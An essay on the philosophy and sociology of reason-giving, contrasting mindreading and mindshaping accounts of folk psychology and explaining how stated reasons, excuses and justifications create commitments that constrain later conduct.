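# Reason-giving as a social practice: how explanations set expectations and constrain later conduct

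## Folk psychology and the explanation of action by reasons

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of understanding people through their beliefs, desires, reasons, character traits and the social norms they live by. Its most familiar product is the reason explanation, which cites what the agent (the person who acted) took to count in favour of the action. People explain strangers, friends and very often themselves this way. Philosophers disagree about what the practice is for. Most have treated it as a way of finding out what goes on in other people's minds. A smaller group argues that it works mainly by holding people to shared norms, so that someone who gives a reason for what she did also gives others something to hold her to. The answer matters to clinicians and courts, since both rely on the reasons people give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*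 (1997, last revised in November 2025) adds large language models to the areas where the question matters.

In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) describes a Dr Jones who darts into her office because she does not want a scheming colleague to tell her why she should support him at the next departmental meeting. Anyone who has worked in an office understands this explanation at once, though an onlooker would see only a woman, a man and a door. People readily attribute minds even to moving shapes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. Viewers typically described what the shapes wanted and felt, and their stories agreed to a surprising degree.

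### The standard view

Suppose Jones leaves through a door to avoid a man she believes is after her vote, and a colleague sees her go. On what McGeer calls the standard view, the colleague has to infer her reasons. Her beliefs and desires are inner states that cause her behaviour, nobody else can observe them directly, and folk psychology is the skill of working out which ones she has. The colleague must attribute attitudes to her (believing, wanting), give each attitude a content (that the man is after her vote), and grasp how they combine, since the belief that the man is coming would not send her through the door without the wish to avoid him. The colleague can then explain what she did and predict that she will take the back stairs tomorrow. Philosophers who hold the standard view usually treat explanation and prediction as symmetrical, with both using the same inference in opposite directions.

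There are two competing accounts of how people make this inference. According to theory-theory, people have a tacit theory of mind, a set of general principles they rarely put into words. One principle might be that someone who wants something, and believes that a certain act will get it, will tend to do that act if nothing interferes. The colleague applies the theory to Jones much as an engineer applies mechanics to a bridge. Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Jerry Fodor and others place it in an inborn module, a mental device that does only this job. Alison Gopnik and her collaborators think that each child builds the theory from evidence, as a scientist would, and typically adds the concept of a false belief at about age four.

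Simulation theorists think that people can do without the theory. The colleague's own mind already turns beliefs and desires into decisions, so he can use it to understand Jones. In Alvin Goldman's version, he picks out the action he wants to understand, feeds pretend beliefs and desires into his own decision-making while it is offline, and then attributes the relevant states to Jones. This requires no stored information about what makes people tick because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* puts it, "We just do the ticking for them." Some philosophers combine the two accounts. The two camps disagree about the mechanism but agree that the aim is to be right about what is already in Jones's head.

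Peter Carruthers argued in a 2025 book that the standard view, which explains action by belief and desire, deals badly with habits, fast skilled performance and many emotional reactions. Jones, for example, may well bolt before she has formed any view about the meeting. The standard view also fits some cultures less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on folk psychology reviews studies of cultures whose explanations rely more on the situation, a person's traits or supernatural causes. Anthropologists report that people in Pacific societies widely assert that it is impossible or extremely difficult to know what others think. Pluralists accept that people attribute beliefs and desires, but point out that people also use conventions and stereotypes, and that they do all this to coordinate with each other and justify themselves as well as to predict behavior.

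### Three things called a reason

Three different explanations of why Jones went into her office may all be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them by the question each one answers.

- A **normative reason** is a fact that favours the act. Perhaps a student was waiting inside.
- A **motivating reason** is what the agent took to favour the act, and acted on: that the colleague was about to ask for her vote.
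- An **explanatory reason** helps to explain why the act happened, and it need not have favoured the act or entered into her thinking at all. Perhaps she had slept badly and had no patience left.

One fact can play more than one of these roles, but the difference between them is clearest when the agent is wrong. Suppose that no student was waiting, and that the colleague only wanted to return an umbrella. Then nothing favoured hiding from him. Jones still acted on the consideration that he was coming to lobby her, which was false. Her dash is explained by the true fact that she *believed* he was coming to lobby her. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place. His jealousy helps to explain the killing, but he does not treat it as a consideration in favour of killing her.

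For much of the twentieth century, philosophers took motivating reasons to be mental states. Only a minority of philosophers now hold this view, and one argument against it appeals to how people deliberate and talk. If the colleague asks Jones about the corridor, she will say "you were after my vote", and hardly ever "I was in a state of believing that you were after my vote". Her answer is a claim about the world, which he can check, dispute or accept as good enough, whereas a report on her mental state would give him much less to dispute.

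A person can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. Suppose Jones knew a student was waiting but went in only to avoid her colleague. "I had a student waiting" would be true, and a good reason for going in, but it would not explain why she went. Donald Davidson used this kind of case in 1963 to argue that the reason a person acts on must be among the causes of the act. A stated reason can therefore be a good one and still be the wrong explanation. Jones may offer the student as a cover story, or she may sincerely believe that the student was why she went in, which psychologists call confabulation.

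### Predicting that she will, expecting that she should

The colleague has more at stake than a correct explanation. Suppose the department has a custom that members hear each other out before a vote. He has watched Jones dodge him twice this week and thinks she will probably do it again, yet he also expects her to stop and listen. These attitudes are consistent because "expect" has two uses. Basu (2023), in *The Ethics of Expectations*, offers a test for telling them apart. A teacher can say that she expects her students to do the reading but does not believe they will, whereas it sounds absurd to say that one expects rain tomorrow but does not believe it will rain.

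A predictive expectation is a belief that someone will do something. A normative expectation is that she should do it, so a failure calls for an account as well as a better prediction. As the teacher's case shows, people can hold the normative kind without the predictive kind. The reverse also happens. Björnsson, in *Responsibility*, takes up Cheshire Calhoun's observation that people predict good deeds that nobody has a duty to do. If Jones usually brings biscuits to the meeting, her colleagues will look forward to them but have no complaint if she forgets.

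Predictive and normative expectations differ in what people correct after a mismatch. Basu borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper goes round a grocery with a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into the cart. If the contents of the cart differ from the shopper's list, the shopper has made a mistake in the shopping. If they differ from the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake in the writing and must change the list. A failed prediction is the detective's sort of mistake. When Jones surprises everyone by stopping for a chat, her colleague only has to correct his forecast, but when she breaks the custom, her conduct needs correcting. Basu points out that the comparison is limited, because a shopping list expresses what someone wants, and students have no particular reason to care what their teacher wants. A normative expectation needs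 something more to bind the person, and in Jones's department that is the custom.

Margaret Urban Walker bases her account of trust on the same distinction. According to Wilburn's review of *Moral Repair*, Walker holds that trusting a person means relying on her and also holding her responsible for behaving as she should. If she fails, the person who trusted her feels resentment and wants a response that reaffirms the norm she broke, which a more accurate prediction of her behavior would not provide.

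McGeer makes a parallel claim about puzzling behaviour in general. When a member of their own community says or does something odd, people usually ask her for an explanation or an excuse rather than revise their theory of her. If they find her answer inadequate, they press her to conform from then on. McGeer bases this on ordinary experience, not a count of cases, and people can both revise their theory and demand an explanation. The colleague can conclude that Jones will almost certainly never stop for him and still have a complaint against her.

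He wants an account from her, meaning a statement that explains conduct others found unexpected or improper. If the charge is that she behaved badly, she has two main defences, which J. L. Austin distinguished in the 1950s. An **excuse** admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it, for example because she was lost in thought and did not see him. A **justification** accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, for example because she saw him but went in to help a student who was in tears. The justification cites a normative reason, while the excuse only explains what she did, since failing to notice a man does not count in favour of walking past him. If the colleague accepts the excuse, the custom is unchanged. If he accepts the justification, he has allowed that a distressed student comes before a colleague with a vote to win, and the next person in Jones's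 position can appeal to that.

The line between justification and excuse is less clear when someone acts on an innocent mistake. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons describes a host who offers guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned. Some philosophers think he may be justified in offering it, given what he knew. Others reply that offering it was wrong, whatever he knew, and that his ignorance only excuses him.

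### The normative view

Demanding and giving reasons looks peripheral if folk psychology exists to detect mental states, but it is close to central on the rival view, normative (or regulative) folk psychology. Fernández Castro, in *Regulation, Normativity and Folk Psychology*, lists Kristin Andrews, Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki among this view's defenders. They hold that folk psychology mainly keeps people to shared norms and shapes their minds to fit, and that it predicts them well partly because of that. Chess players, for example, can follow each other's thinking because each has learnt to think as chess requires. Mindshaping is the general term for any social process that makes people's minds and conduct fit shared expectations, including the effect of one's own statements on oneself. Zawidzki and Tison (2025), in *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, count imitation, teaching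 and the stories people tell about themselves among its mechanisms. Applied to the giving of reasons, the central claim is that a reason sets expectations about later conduct as well as explaining past conduct. Suppose Jones tells her colleague that she never discusses a vote before she has read the papers. Whether or not this accurately explains the scene in the corridor, he now knows when to come back. He may fairly object if he finds her the next morning discussing the same vote with somebody else, the papers still unread. And if the department doesn't challenge her reason, other members can start to use it.

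Some of the evidence for this view concerns prediction in general. McGeer argues that if understanding depends on shared norms, people should best understand those who share theirs. Everyday experience seems to support this, since the nods and bows of an unfamiliar culture are hard to interpret. McGeer adds that non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as autistic people have understanding them. This is hard to explain if non-autistic people simply have a working device for reading minds. Simulation theorists can explain it more easily, since a person who uses his own mind as the model should also do worst with minds unlike his own.

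This view faces two objections. People can predict the behaviour of a squirrel, which has never learnt a human norm, and humans seem to be rational by nature, up to a point, without training. McGeer grants both facts. Any flexible animal that survives must roughly believe what its evidence supports and do what serves its needs, so an observer can predict its behaviour by asking what it ought to do. Unlike other animals, humans can also state such norms, argue over them and use them to correct themselves. This answers the objections but weakens the view, because it concedes that a fair amount of everyday prediction would work without mindshaping.

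The claim about reasons therefore needs its own evidence. Showing that stated reasons help people predict behavior is not enough, because the standard view already accounts for that. If Jones's remark about the papers reports a settled preference, her colleague can predict from it as he would from any other sign of that preference. The informative cases are those in which the report is false. If Jones invented the rule on the spot and a reason is only a report, her remark should be a poor guide to what she does next. But if giving the reason commits her, she may start reading the papers first, which would make the rule true.

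Hearers' reactions to a lapse are also informative. People who wanted only information should respond to Jones's inconsistency by discounting what she says about herself. If they also object, ask for a further account or feel wronged, they had taken her reason as something she must live up to. It would count against the normative view if people who had given a reason later behaved just like similar people who had given none, or if their hearers treated a lapse like an inaccurate weather forecast.

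## Why a stated reason commits the person who gives it

When Jones tells her colleague that she never discusses a vote before reading the papers, he will feel entitled to complain if she does, even though she made no promise and seems only to have described a habit. Anyone who holds the normative view has to explain where that entitlement comes from. Several philosophers and psychologists have tried, and they agree that giving a reason changes what others may demand of the speaker. But they do not all propose the same mechanism, and some of their best examples can be explained without assuming that the speaker committed herself to anything.

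### Minds trained like chess players

McGeer starts with chess. A beginner can learn the rules from a book in an afternoon, but to play well she has to learn to picture the board several moves ahead and notice threats. She learns this mostly from opponents who punish or point out her mistakes. As her play comes to fit the rules and strategies, she begins to understand other players. When an opponent moves his bishop, she sees at once that he is after her queen, which an untrained bystander would miss. Her opponents can now follow her play just as easily. McGeer calls this a practice-dependent gain, because only people who have trained in the practice get it.

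The gain disappears when somebody plays nonsensically. Suppose the man moves his rook diagonally. A scientist studying his behaviour might look for the private rule he is following, but a chess player tells him that rooks don't move like that. If a move is odd but legal, she considers whether she is the one who is mistaken. McGeer draws three lessons from this. Learning chess is mainly learning to regulate one's own thoughts and moves to fit the game. A competent player can make mistakes, but she must be open to correction and ready to correct others. She also always needs other players, because they keep each other up to standard.

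McGeer sees folk psychology as a practice of the same kind, with many more rules. Evidential norms govern what a person should believe, given what she has seen and heard. Evaluative norms govern what she should want, given her needs and the people she lives among. Executive norms govern what she should do, given what she believes and wants. Each culture adds its own norms, including how long one person may look another in the eye. McGeer therefore predicts that people will best understand those who share their norms.

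Some newer evidence fits this. Apperly and Fernández Castro (2026), in *Mindshaping*, summarise separate talks from a symposium. Apperly gave a new mindreading task to 2,500 adolescents and adults. He reports that people more easily read the minds of those similar to themselves, and that the best mindreaders overall were those who coped with varying degrees of similarity. Simulation theory also predicts the similarity effect.

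McGeer's account of self-knowledge is more directly relevant to stated reasons. People ordinarily accept what someone says about her own mind. McGeer thinks the speaker's authority is more like an author's than a matter of having access that others lack, which is the standard view. If someone asks Jones whether she really believes that her colleague is scheming, she will usually think about him and what he did before the last vote, rather than inspect her own mental states. By answering, she settles what she thinks, and she then has to act accordingly. If she doesn't, describing her inner states more carefully won't help, and she must change either what she does or what she says she believes. McGeer points out that people get angry with hypocrites, who do neither. A speaker keeps her authority after a single lapse, provided she puts things right.

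Reason explanations are a harder case because they concern the past. If Jones says that she went into her office because a student was waiting, but she really went in to hide, her statement stays false however many students she sees afterwards. She can still treat a waiting student as a good enough reason to cut a conversation short in future, whether the student is waiting for her or for her colleague. In his part of Apperly and Fernández Castro's symposium, Fernández Castro distinguishes two sides of ascribing a mental state to someone, a backward-looking evaluation that justifies what she did and a forward-looking prescription of how she should act from now on. On this view, Jones's explanation can be false about why she went into her office and still commit her to how she acts later.

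### The folk psychological spiral

In *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, Andrews (2015) follows the process over several rounds. She doubts that people usually predict each other's behaviour from its causes, because any behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire, and people who had to find the right one would be wrong too often. But people do know roughly which behaviour is acceptable. They can't tell whether the next customer in a grocery store will take a cart or a basket, but they expect her not to sing an aria.

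The spiral begins with an expectation of this sort. If the person meets it, others can coordinate with her, they become surer of it, and she comes under more pressure to continue. Someone who has watched Putri drink tea every morning for a year will wonder what is wrong when she refuses it, but would worry much less after watching her for only five mornings. If the person fails to meet the expectation, others look for an explanation, and she has to justify herself. Her explanation creates a new expectation, which she then has to meet. Andrews calls this a spiral because each round starts from a different place.

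In her main example, she arrives late to a meeting and finds her colleagues waiting and irritated. She might blame the traffic, which distances her from the lateness and may well satisfy them. But traffic is usually heavy at that hour, so by giving this excuse she commits herself to planning for it in future, and she can use it only once in a while. Or she might defend herself by saying she thought they wouldn't need her for the first few items, so she stopped for a coffee and a croissant. If they did need her, they may accept that there was a misunderstanding, but they will tell her they needed her, and she cannot give that explanation again.

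Andrews also uses the spiral to explain how groups change. In an invented example, early humans hunt together and know fire only as a danger. After a hunt, one of them shoves all the meat into the flames. The others expected him to eat his share, and they could treat him as a lunatic. If they want to keep him in the group, they look for an explanation instead, perhaps by copying him and tasting the result. They find that cooked meat is better, so his behaviour now makes sense, and the group comes to expect people to cook. Here the group adjusts to one member, unlike the earlier case in which the latecomer had to adjust to her colleagues. The taste of the meat accounts for much of the hunters' change of mind, but the example still illustrates how an explanation, once the group accepts it, can license others to do the same, much as precedent does in law.

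### Keeping score

Andrews leaves fairly open what a speaker commits herself to when she explains herself. The American philosopher Robert Brandom gives a detailed account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes conversation as a game in which every participant keeps score on the others. The score records each speaker's commitments, which are the claims she is answerable for, and her entitlements, which are the commitments she has a right to. A new claim changes the score in several ways. The speaker becomes committed to it and to whatever follows from it, whether or not she has noticed what follows. She has to defend it if someone challenges her on good grounds. Her hearers may repeat it on her authority and refer doubters back to her. She also loses her right to any claim incompatible with it.

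After Jones's remark about the papers, her colleague enters in his score that she will not discuss a vote until she has read the papers for it. He knows that the papers for Friday's vote have not gone out yet, so he also enters that she will not discuss that vote today. Jones may not know about the delay, and then her own score lacks the second entry. Some quarrels over what a person "committed herself to" come from differences like this. If he then overhears her canvassing for Friday's vote, her conduct conflicts with her claim, and he can ask her to explain the conduct or withdraw the claim. His complaint does not depend on what she was thinking when she made the remark.

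Brandom treats reasons for action similarly. Someone who says "a student was waiting, so I went in" endorses the step from the waiting student to going in, and if that step was good on Tuesday, it is also good on Thursday unless something relevant has changed. The scope of the endorsement depends on the kind of reason. If Jones had said that she went in to keep dry, she would have endorsed going in on other days when she wants to keep dry. If she cites her duty as a teacher, she endorses the step for anyone with that duty, including her colleague, who may later give her the same reason for going into his own office.

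*Making Folk Psychology Explicit* applies this model to everyday explanation. People usually explain an action by citing a fact, as in "He bought her a present because it is her birthday." On this account, they mention beliefs and desires only after keeping some track of the agent's commitments. A speaker who says "He *thought* it was her birthday" makes the buyer answerable for the date and remains free to disagree.

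In his 2013 book *Mindshaping*, Zawidzki builds on Brandom and treats ascribing a belief to someone as assigning them a commitment. He explains talk about hidden mental states by its usefulness to people who have failed to live up to a commitment. His example, which Andrews quotes, is a scout who tells her hunting party that there is a large herd to the north. They go north and find nothing, and her reputation as a partner is in danger. She can save some of it by explaining what she believed at the time. She was travelling at night, got lost, and thought she was heading north when she was going east. This explanation also commits her, because the others can now expect her to check her bearings the next time she goes out in the dark. Zawidzki thinks the use of mental-state talk for prediction derives from its use in shaping people.

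In *What Is Mindshaping?*, Zawidzki (2026) puts shaping first because he thinks it solves what he calls the holism problem. What people do depends on their whole network of beliefs and desires. The same event may frighten one person and leave another indifferent, because they know different things about it. Any finite stretch of behaviour therefore fits endlessly many possible thoughts, and Zawidzki does not see how an observer could choose among them under either theory-theory or simulation theory. He argues that mindshaping makes minds similar enough for observers to ignore most of the possibilities. Following Brandom, he now presents social cognition as a kind of norm cognition.

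There is still a dispute about whether "because" states a cause in explanations such as "I went in because a student was waiting". If it does, a reason explanation is at least partly a report on what happened. Zawidzki has objected that people also use "because" when they rationalise after the fact. Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, answers that the causal reading is simpler, since the word then works the same way in talk about people as in talk about everything else. He concedes that neither side has a quick argument. The dispute makes little difference to the question of commitment, since Jones can be answerable for a claim about causes as much as for any other claim.

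### Reasons and reputations

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber reach a similar view from evolutionary psychology. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) they propose that human reasoning has two functions, both social. People produce arguments to persuade listeners who are wary of false information, and reasons to justify themselves. Mercier and Sperber write that people who explain themselves "let others know what to expect of them" and also indicate what they expect of others. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (Dogramaci 2020) quotes and disputes these passages. Listeners use the reasons to decide whom to trust. Mercier and Sperber think that people choose their reasons mainly for their value as justifications, and that the causal role people give them is largely fictitious.

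Dogramaci objects that this is not yet an explanation. Mercier and Sperber use "function" in the biological sense, for an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. He argues that saying people give reasons to manage their reputations is like saying they sleep to rest. It may well be true, but it explains nothing until someone says how rest benefits them. He cannot see what benefit could come from advertising reasons that are not typically one's real motives, or how listeners could use them to make good decisions about trust.

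Mercier and Sperber could reply to this, because they also describe reasons as a way to express commitments. Suppose Jones made up her rule about the papers. If she now keeps to it, her colleague still benefits because he knows when to come back, and she benefits because he no longer stops her in the corridor. This reply works only if people fairly often live up to the reasons they give, including the invented ones. Mercier and Sperber need that to be true as much as McGeer does, and an argument about evolution cannot establish it.

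Even then the reply would not explain where the ability came from. Dogramaci asks why reasoning should have evolved for social purposes alone, when Pleistocene hunter-gatherers surely had plenty to gain from thinking well by themselves. Philosophers remain divided on whether individual reasoning originates in conversation. According to Christopher Gauker, who endorsed Stovall and Koreň's collection *Why and How We Give and Ask for Reasons* (2026), most of its essays defend some version of that idea, while the rest resist its more extreme forms.

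### Four things that can hold a speaker to her reason

At least four things can happen when a person gives a reason, though these authors often write as if only one does. Andrews's meeting is a good example for distinguishing them.

One explanation for why a stated reason constrains later conduct is that the speaker learns she was mistaken. If someone arrives late to a meeting and says she thought nobody needed her, and her colleagues tell her that they did, she cannot use that excuse again. But an email from the secretary before the meeting would have ruled out the excuse just as well, without her giving any reason. On this account, her explanation mattered only because it prompted the correction. Someone who regarded folk psychology purely as a way to predict behavior could accept this account.

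The traffic excuse works differently. She already knew about the traffic and learned nothing from her colleagues. But now that she has told them about it, they can answer next month, "You told us yourself what that road is like." She has made a public commitment, which requires an audience and stands even if she forgets what she said or never meant it. The strength of such a commitment may also depend on the kind of statement. Westfall, in *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds*, reports Evan Westra's proposal that ordinary people distinguish beliefs that track evidence from "symbolic" beliefs that signal group membership. Westra expects group members to police symbolic beliefs and punish hypocrisy about them. If he is right, a vegetarian who explains an order by her principles has committed herself more strongly than one who says the lentils looked good.

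McGeer is mostly concerned with self-control. The latecomer who has called herself someone who allows for traffic may set her alarm earlier because she wants to act as she has said. A resolution in a private diary could have the same effect. If she oversleeps, her public commitment still holds, and her colleagues have grounds for complaint because her self-control failed.

Finally, other people may reinforce the behaviour by how they treat the person who gave the reason. Andrews describes a similar pressure on someone who gives hardly any reasons himself. Ernie persuades Bert to holiday in Bali, predicting that he will love it. If Bert does, Ernie says "I told you so", and Bert has a reputation as a lover of Bali to keep up. If Bert is miserable, Ernie may blame the heat and book an air-conditioned hotel, and Bert is then under pressure to enjoy the air conditioning and thank him for it.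 Both the prediction and the explanation come from Ernie. This sort of pressure should fade once the other person leaves or stops caring, whereas a resolution might not.

If people who gave a reason in private later act on it, the likely explanation is self-control. If they act on it only when the same audience is watching, they may be responding to pressure or protecting their reputations. If they stop using an excuse after someone corrects them, they may just have learnt a fact. The most direct evidence of a public commitment is what hearers think they may demand of the speaker, and she can be committed in this sense without changing her behaviour at all.

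### Whether shaping minds requires reading them

McGeer and Zawidzki both grant that people read minds as well as shape them, but they hold that shaping comes first and is why reading works as well as it does. Peters (2018) makes the best-developed objection to this view in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, arguing that each depends on the other. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Matteo Mameli, who introduced the word "mindshaping", was already interested in how the two affect each other.

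Peters first disputes the holism argument, on the grounds that stereotypes also narrow the range of thoughts an observer must consider, often by tracking facts that were already there. A defender of mindshaping might answer that stereotypes are accurate only because people grow into them. Peters cites reviews by the psychologist Lee Jussim, who found that self-fulfilling prophecies are real but often modest, and that the accuracy of many stereotypes comes mostly from people's sensitivity to actual frequencies. Peters is also not persuaded by the fact that people criticise a speaker who contradicts herself. They might do so to keep their own readings of her reliable, in which case mindshaping would serve mindreading.

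Peters's main argument is about belief. Anyone who judges that Jane believes it is raining believes something about Jane. People cannot believe things at will, so they need evidence about Jane's state of mind to make this judgment, and gathering that evidence is mindreading. Peters considers three ways to avoid this conclusion.

One response is that the judge only needs evidence of what Jane has committed herself to, and her words provide it. Peters answers that if Jane seems unconvinced by what she is saying, hearers will not treat her as committed to it. This is doubtful, because a man who promises to repay a loan while privately intending not to has still promised, and his creditor has the usual right to complain if he doesn't repay. Signs of insincerity give hearers reason not to rely on a commitment, but they don't mean there is no commitment.

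Another possible answer is that people ascribe the beliefs they would like others to have. Peters replies that even wishful thinkers need some evidence to convince themselves, as research on motivated reasoning has found. The last answer is McGeer's own suggestion that an ascription may become true later because the person makes it true. Peters finds this plausible for what people say about themselves, since they control their own conduct, but much less plausible for what they say about others. Reason explanations are typically about the speaker, so Peters has conceded most of what McGeer needs to explain why Jones's reason commits Jones.

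He also offers evidence that shaping works better when the shaper seems to mean it. In an experiment that Miller and colleagues published in 1975, adults repeatedly told some children that they *were* tidy and others that they *should* be. The first group littered much less, and the effect lasted. The second improved moderately, then went back to littering as much as a comparison group. Peters infers that an ascription has its full effect only if the person making it believes it and the other person can tell, which takes mindreading on both sides. But the experiment compared two kinds of message and did not measure whether the children thought the adults were sincere.

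Zawidzki treats a related difficulty, which he calls bootstrapping, as the main challenge to his hypothesis. People cannot easily shape each other to meet expectations unless they can already tell reliably what others expect. Early childhood is the obvious place to look for a solution, because children imitate adults and learn from them long before they can discuss anyone's beliefs. Ildikó Király takes up the unsettled question of whether imitation and teaching can produce subtle cooperation on their own or need some simple form of mindreading.

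How much of this matters depends on which thesis one wants to defend. Zawidzki and Tison's handbook on mindshaping has 37 chapters, on subjects from language acquisition and memory to elephants, psychotherapy and robots. Ladislav Koreň's chapter treats giving and asking for reasons as a form of mindshaping. In another chapter, Westfall notes that claims about mindshaping range from uncontroversial to radical. He needs only a moderate one, that people regularly shape each other's beliefs, desires and emotions as well as their behaviour. From this he argues that beliefs may be partly like money, real but dependent on what people in a society think and do. A moderate thesis is also enough to support the claim that stating a reason commits the speaker. Even if Jones's colleague needs to read her mind quite well to understand her remark, she may still owe him an explanation when she goes back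 on it.

### Norms for people who are not very rational

Another group of objections began as criticism of Daniel Dennett, who held that people predict someone by working out what a rational agent in her position ought to believe, want and do. Stephen Stich pointed out in 1981 that experiments had found people to be systematically irrational. For instance, they commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Anyone who expected rationality should therefore make systematic mistakes about other people, yet folk psychology works well. McGeer and Andrews need to answer this objection too, because they also think that people predict by norms.

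They can reply that the norms include more than rationality. People also predict from roles, customs, stereotypes and what they know of an individual, and many irrational acts are normal by those standards. Stich may also overestimate how well people predict each other in everyday life. If a woman remarks that it is pouring and then leaves without her umbrella, nobody would have predicted it, and people would naturally ask her why. Someone who thinks that folk psychology exists to regulate people will expect predictions to fail like this, since that is when people demand reasons.

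Stich and Alvin Goldman add that people easily understand some conduct that breaks the norms. Goldman's example is an author who believes every sentence in his book and writes in it that it surely contains mistakes. Readers take him to be modest because they know the conventions of such books. Stich's example is Brown, who spends his holidays in unpleasant places hunting for worthless spiders. Brown is puzzling if one hears only that he went to the Sahara in summer although he hates the heat. Given the explanation "He collects spiders", people can recognise him as a familiar kind of person and know what to expect of him next.

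Jerry Fodor argued that belief-desire psychology could hardly work so well unless beliefs and desires were real inner causes. The regulative answer is that people are predictable because, like drivers, they have learnt rules. Drivers who know the rules of the road can anticipate one another without knowing anything about each other's minds.

These replies are reasonable, but if the norms include every familiar hobby and stereotype, it becomes hard to name any behaviour that would count against the view. We could predict Brown's trip equally well from the generalisation that spider collectors go where the spiders are. But that generalisation omits the fact that his family may demand an explanation from him, and may object if he spent the fortnight by a pool.

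### Reasons without words

Andrews and Zawidzki disagree about whether any of this requires language. Zawidzki thinks people need language to justify themselves by their beliefs and desires, because words can reveal beliefs and desires that behaviour conceals. Andrews replies that speech is another kind of behaviour, no more transparent than the rest. A scout who could not speak might lead the hunters back to the landmark where he got lost and act out that he had meant to turn the other way.

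She supports this with reports about animals that cover different parts of the spiral. The psychologist Anne Russon was placing one jackfruit seed on each piece of coconut shell when a young orangutan called Daidai firmly moved two seeds together. Russon separated them, and Daidai moved them together again. When a dolphin called Circe made errors in training, her trainer, Diana Reiss, stepped back and waited. When Reiss accidentally fed her a fish with its spiny tail still on, Circe spat it out, swam to the far side of the pool and stayed there looking at her. Reiss later tested this formally, and Circe did it consistently. Both animals appear to object when someone breaks a pattern they have come to expect.

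Andrews has less evidence about explanation. She and Russon saw no sign that orangutans explain their own unusual behaviour. Her one case is Panbanisha, a bonobo raised among humans. When Sue Savage-Rumbaugh asked her why she was biting a bowl, Panbanisha opened her mouth and touched a back tooth. This may have been an explanation without speech, although the question was in English and the person asking it was ready to interpret the reply. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone later held Panbanisha to what she had conveyed, or that she behaved as if they might. The animal evidence therefore doesn't show that explanations commit the animals that give them. A gesture may be enough to excuse a wrong turning, but it is hard to see how Jones could use one to convey that she never discusses a vote before she has read the papers.

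## Which reasons a community accepts: studies of accounts in everyday life

Andrews's latecomer and Zawidzki's scout are invented, so they cannot show which reasons real people accept. Sociologists have studied the reasons that real people give. One of the first was the American C. Wright Mills, who asked in *Situated actions and vocabularies of motives* (1940) how talk about motives helps people coordinate, and argued against tracing such talk back to private states. He pointed out that hearers take it as a sign of what the speaker will do next.

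According to Mills, each setting has its own vocabulary of motives, a stock of reasons people there will accept when asked why they did something. Jones can tell her department that a student was waiting. She can tell a friend that she cannot stand the man, which may be closer to the truth but would be badly received at work. Mills also thought that the vocabulary affects people before they say anything. Someone tempted to do something can ask herself how she would explain it, and if she can't think of an acceptable answer, she may not do it. This claim goes further than Andrews's folk psychological spiral, where the pressure comes from an explanation someone has already given. It is also harder to check, because the evidence would be things people decided not to do. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) argues that nobody had yet carried out the research on vocabularies that Mills proposed,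 and that sociologists had studied talk about motives instead.

### What makes an account acceptable

Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, compiled the best-known list of such reasons. They kept Austin's distinction between excuses and justifications, divided each into types, and took four of the justifications from Gresham Sykes and David Matza's earlier work on juvenile delinquents.

| Type | What the speaker claims | Example |
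| --- | --- | --- |
| Excuse: accident | Chance or clumsiness caused it | A traffic jam made me late |
| Excuse: defeasibility | I lacked the knowledge or the free will | I didn't know that telling her would make her cry |
| Excuse: biological drives | My body made me do it | Men are like that |
| Excuse: scapegoating | Someone else provoked it | I get into fights because other girls tell lies |
| Justification: denial of injury | It did no harm that matters | I only borrowed the car |
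| Justification: denial of the victim | The victim deserved it | He was an enemy |
| Justification: condemning the condemners | Others do as bad or worse and get away with it | Everybody fiddles their expenses |
| Justification: appeal to loyalties | I did it for people I owe loyalty to | I was protecting a friend |
| Justification: sad tale | My past explains what I am now | I was studying at night on top of a job |
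| Justification: self-fulfilment | It makes me a fuller person | LSD expands my consciousness |

Scott and Lyman drew on ethnographies, autobiographies and their own interviews, and offered the types of excuse as illustrations. Their list is therefore good evidence of the range of reasons people try, but not of how often each one works.

Scott and Lyman call an account "honoured" when the hearers accept it and the relationship returns to normal. Acceptance depends largely on what the hearers already take for granted. A man who explains his low spirits by family problems will usually satisfy people, because they assume that family problems are depressing. He can give the same answer if they ask why he drinks or why he hasn't married. He doesn't have to believe it himself, since others can hardly claim not to understand it. But if a millionaire says he is depressed because he is a failure,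 people will be puzzled, because they assume that millionaires are successful.

Scott and Lyman call an account illegitimate if hearers refuse it because it is too weak for the offence or because their circle does not recognise that kind of reason. People may forgive someone who carelessly lets a pet turtle drown, but the same carelessness will hardly excuse letting a baby drown. A drug user can perhaps justify himself to bohemian friends, but he will fail in court. Scott and Lyman call an account unreasonable if hearers cannot connect it with anything they know about why people act. One secretary explained that she had put her arm in a lit oven because voices told her to, as a punishment for her evil nature. Her explanation became a ground for committing her to an asylum.

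Other people also learn from a refusal which reasons will fail. Organisations give their members a ready-made reason, that the rules required it, and hearers usually find this at least reasonable because they know that people follow rules. Scott and Lyman cite the Nazi war crimes trials as a dramatic case in which the gravity of the acts discredited this reason. A soldier who later receives a criminal order can know before obeying that the order may not excuse him. They also quote the seventeenth-century jurist John Selden, who held that the law rejects ignorance of the law as an excuse because everyone would plead it and nobody could refute them, not because everyone knows the law. His objection would apply even to a defendant who really was ignorant.

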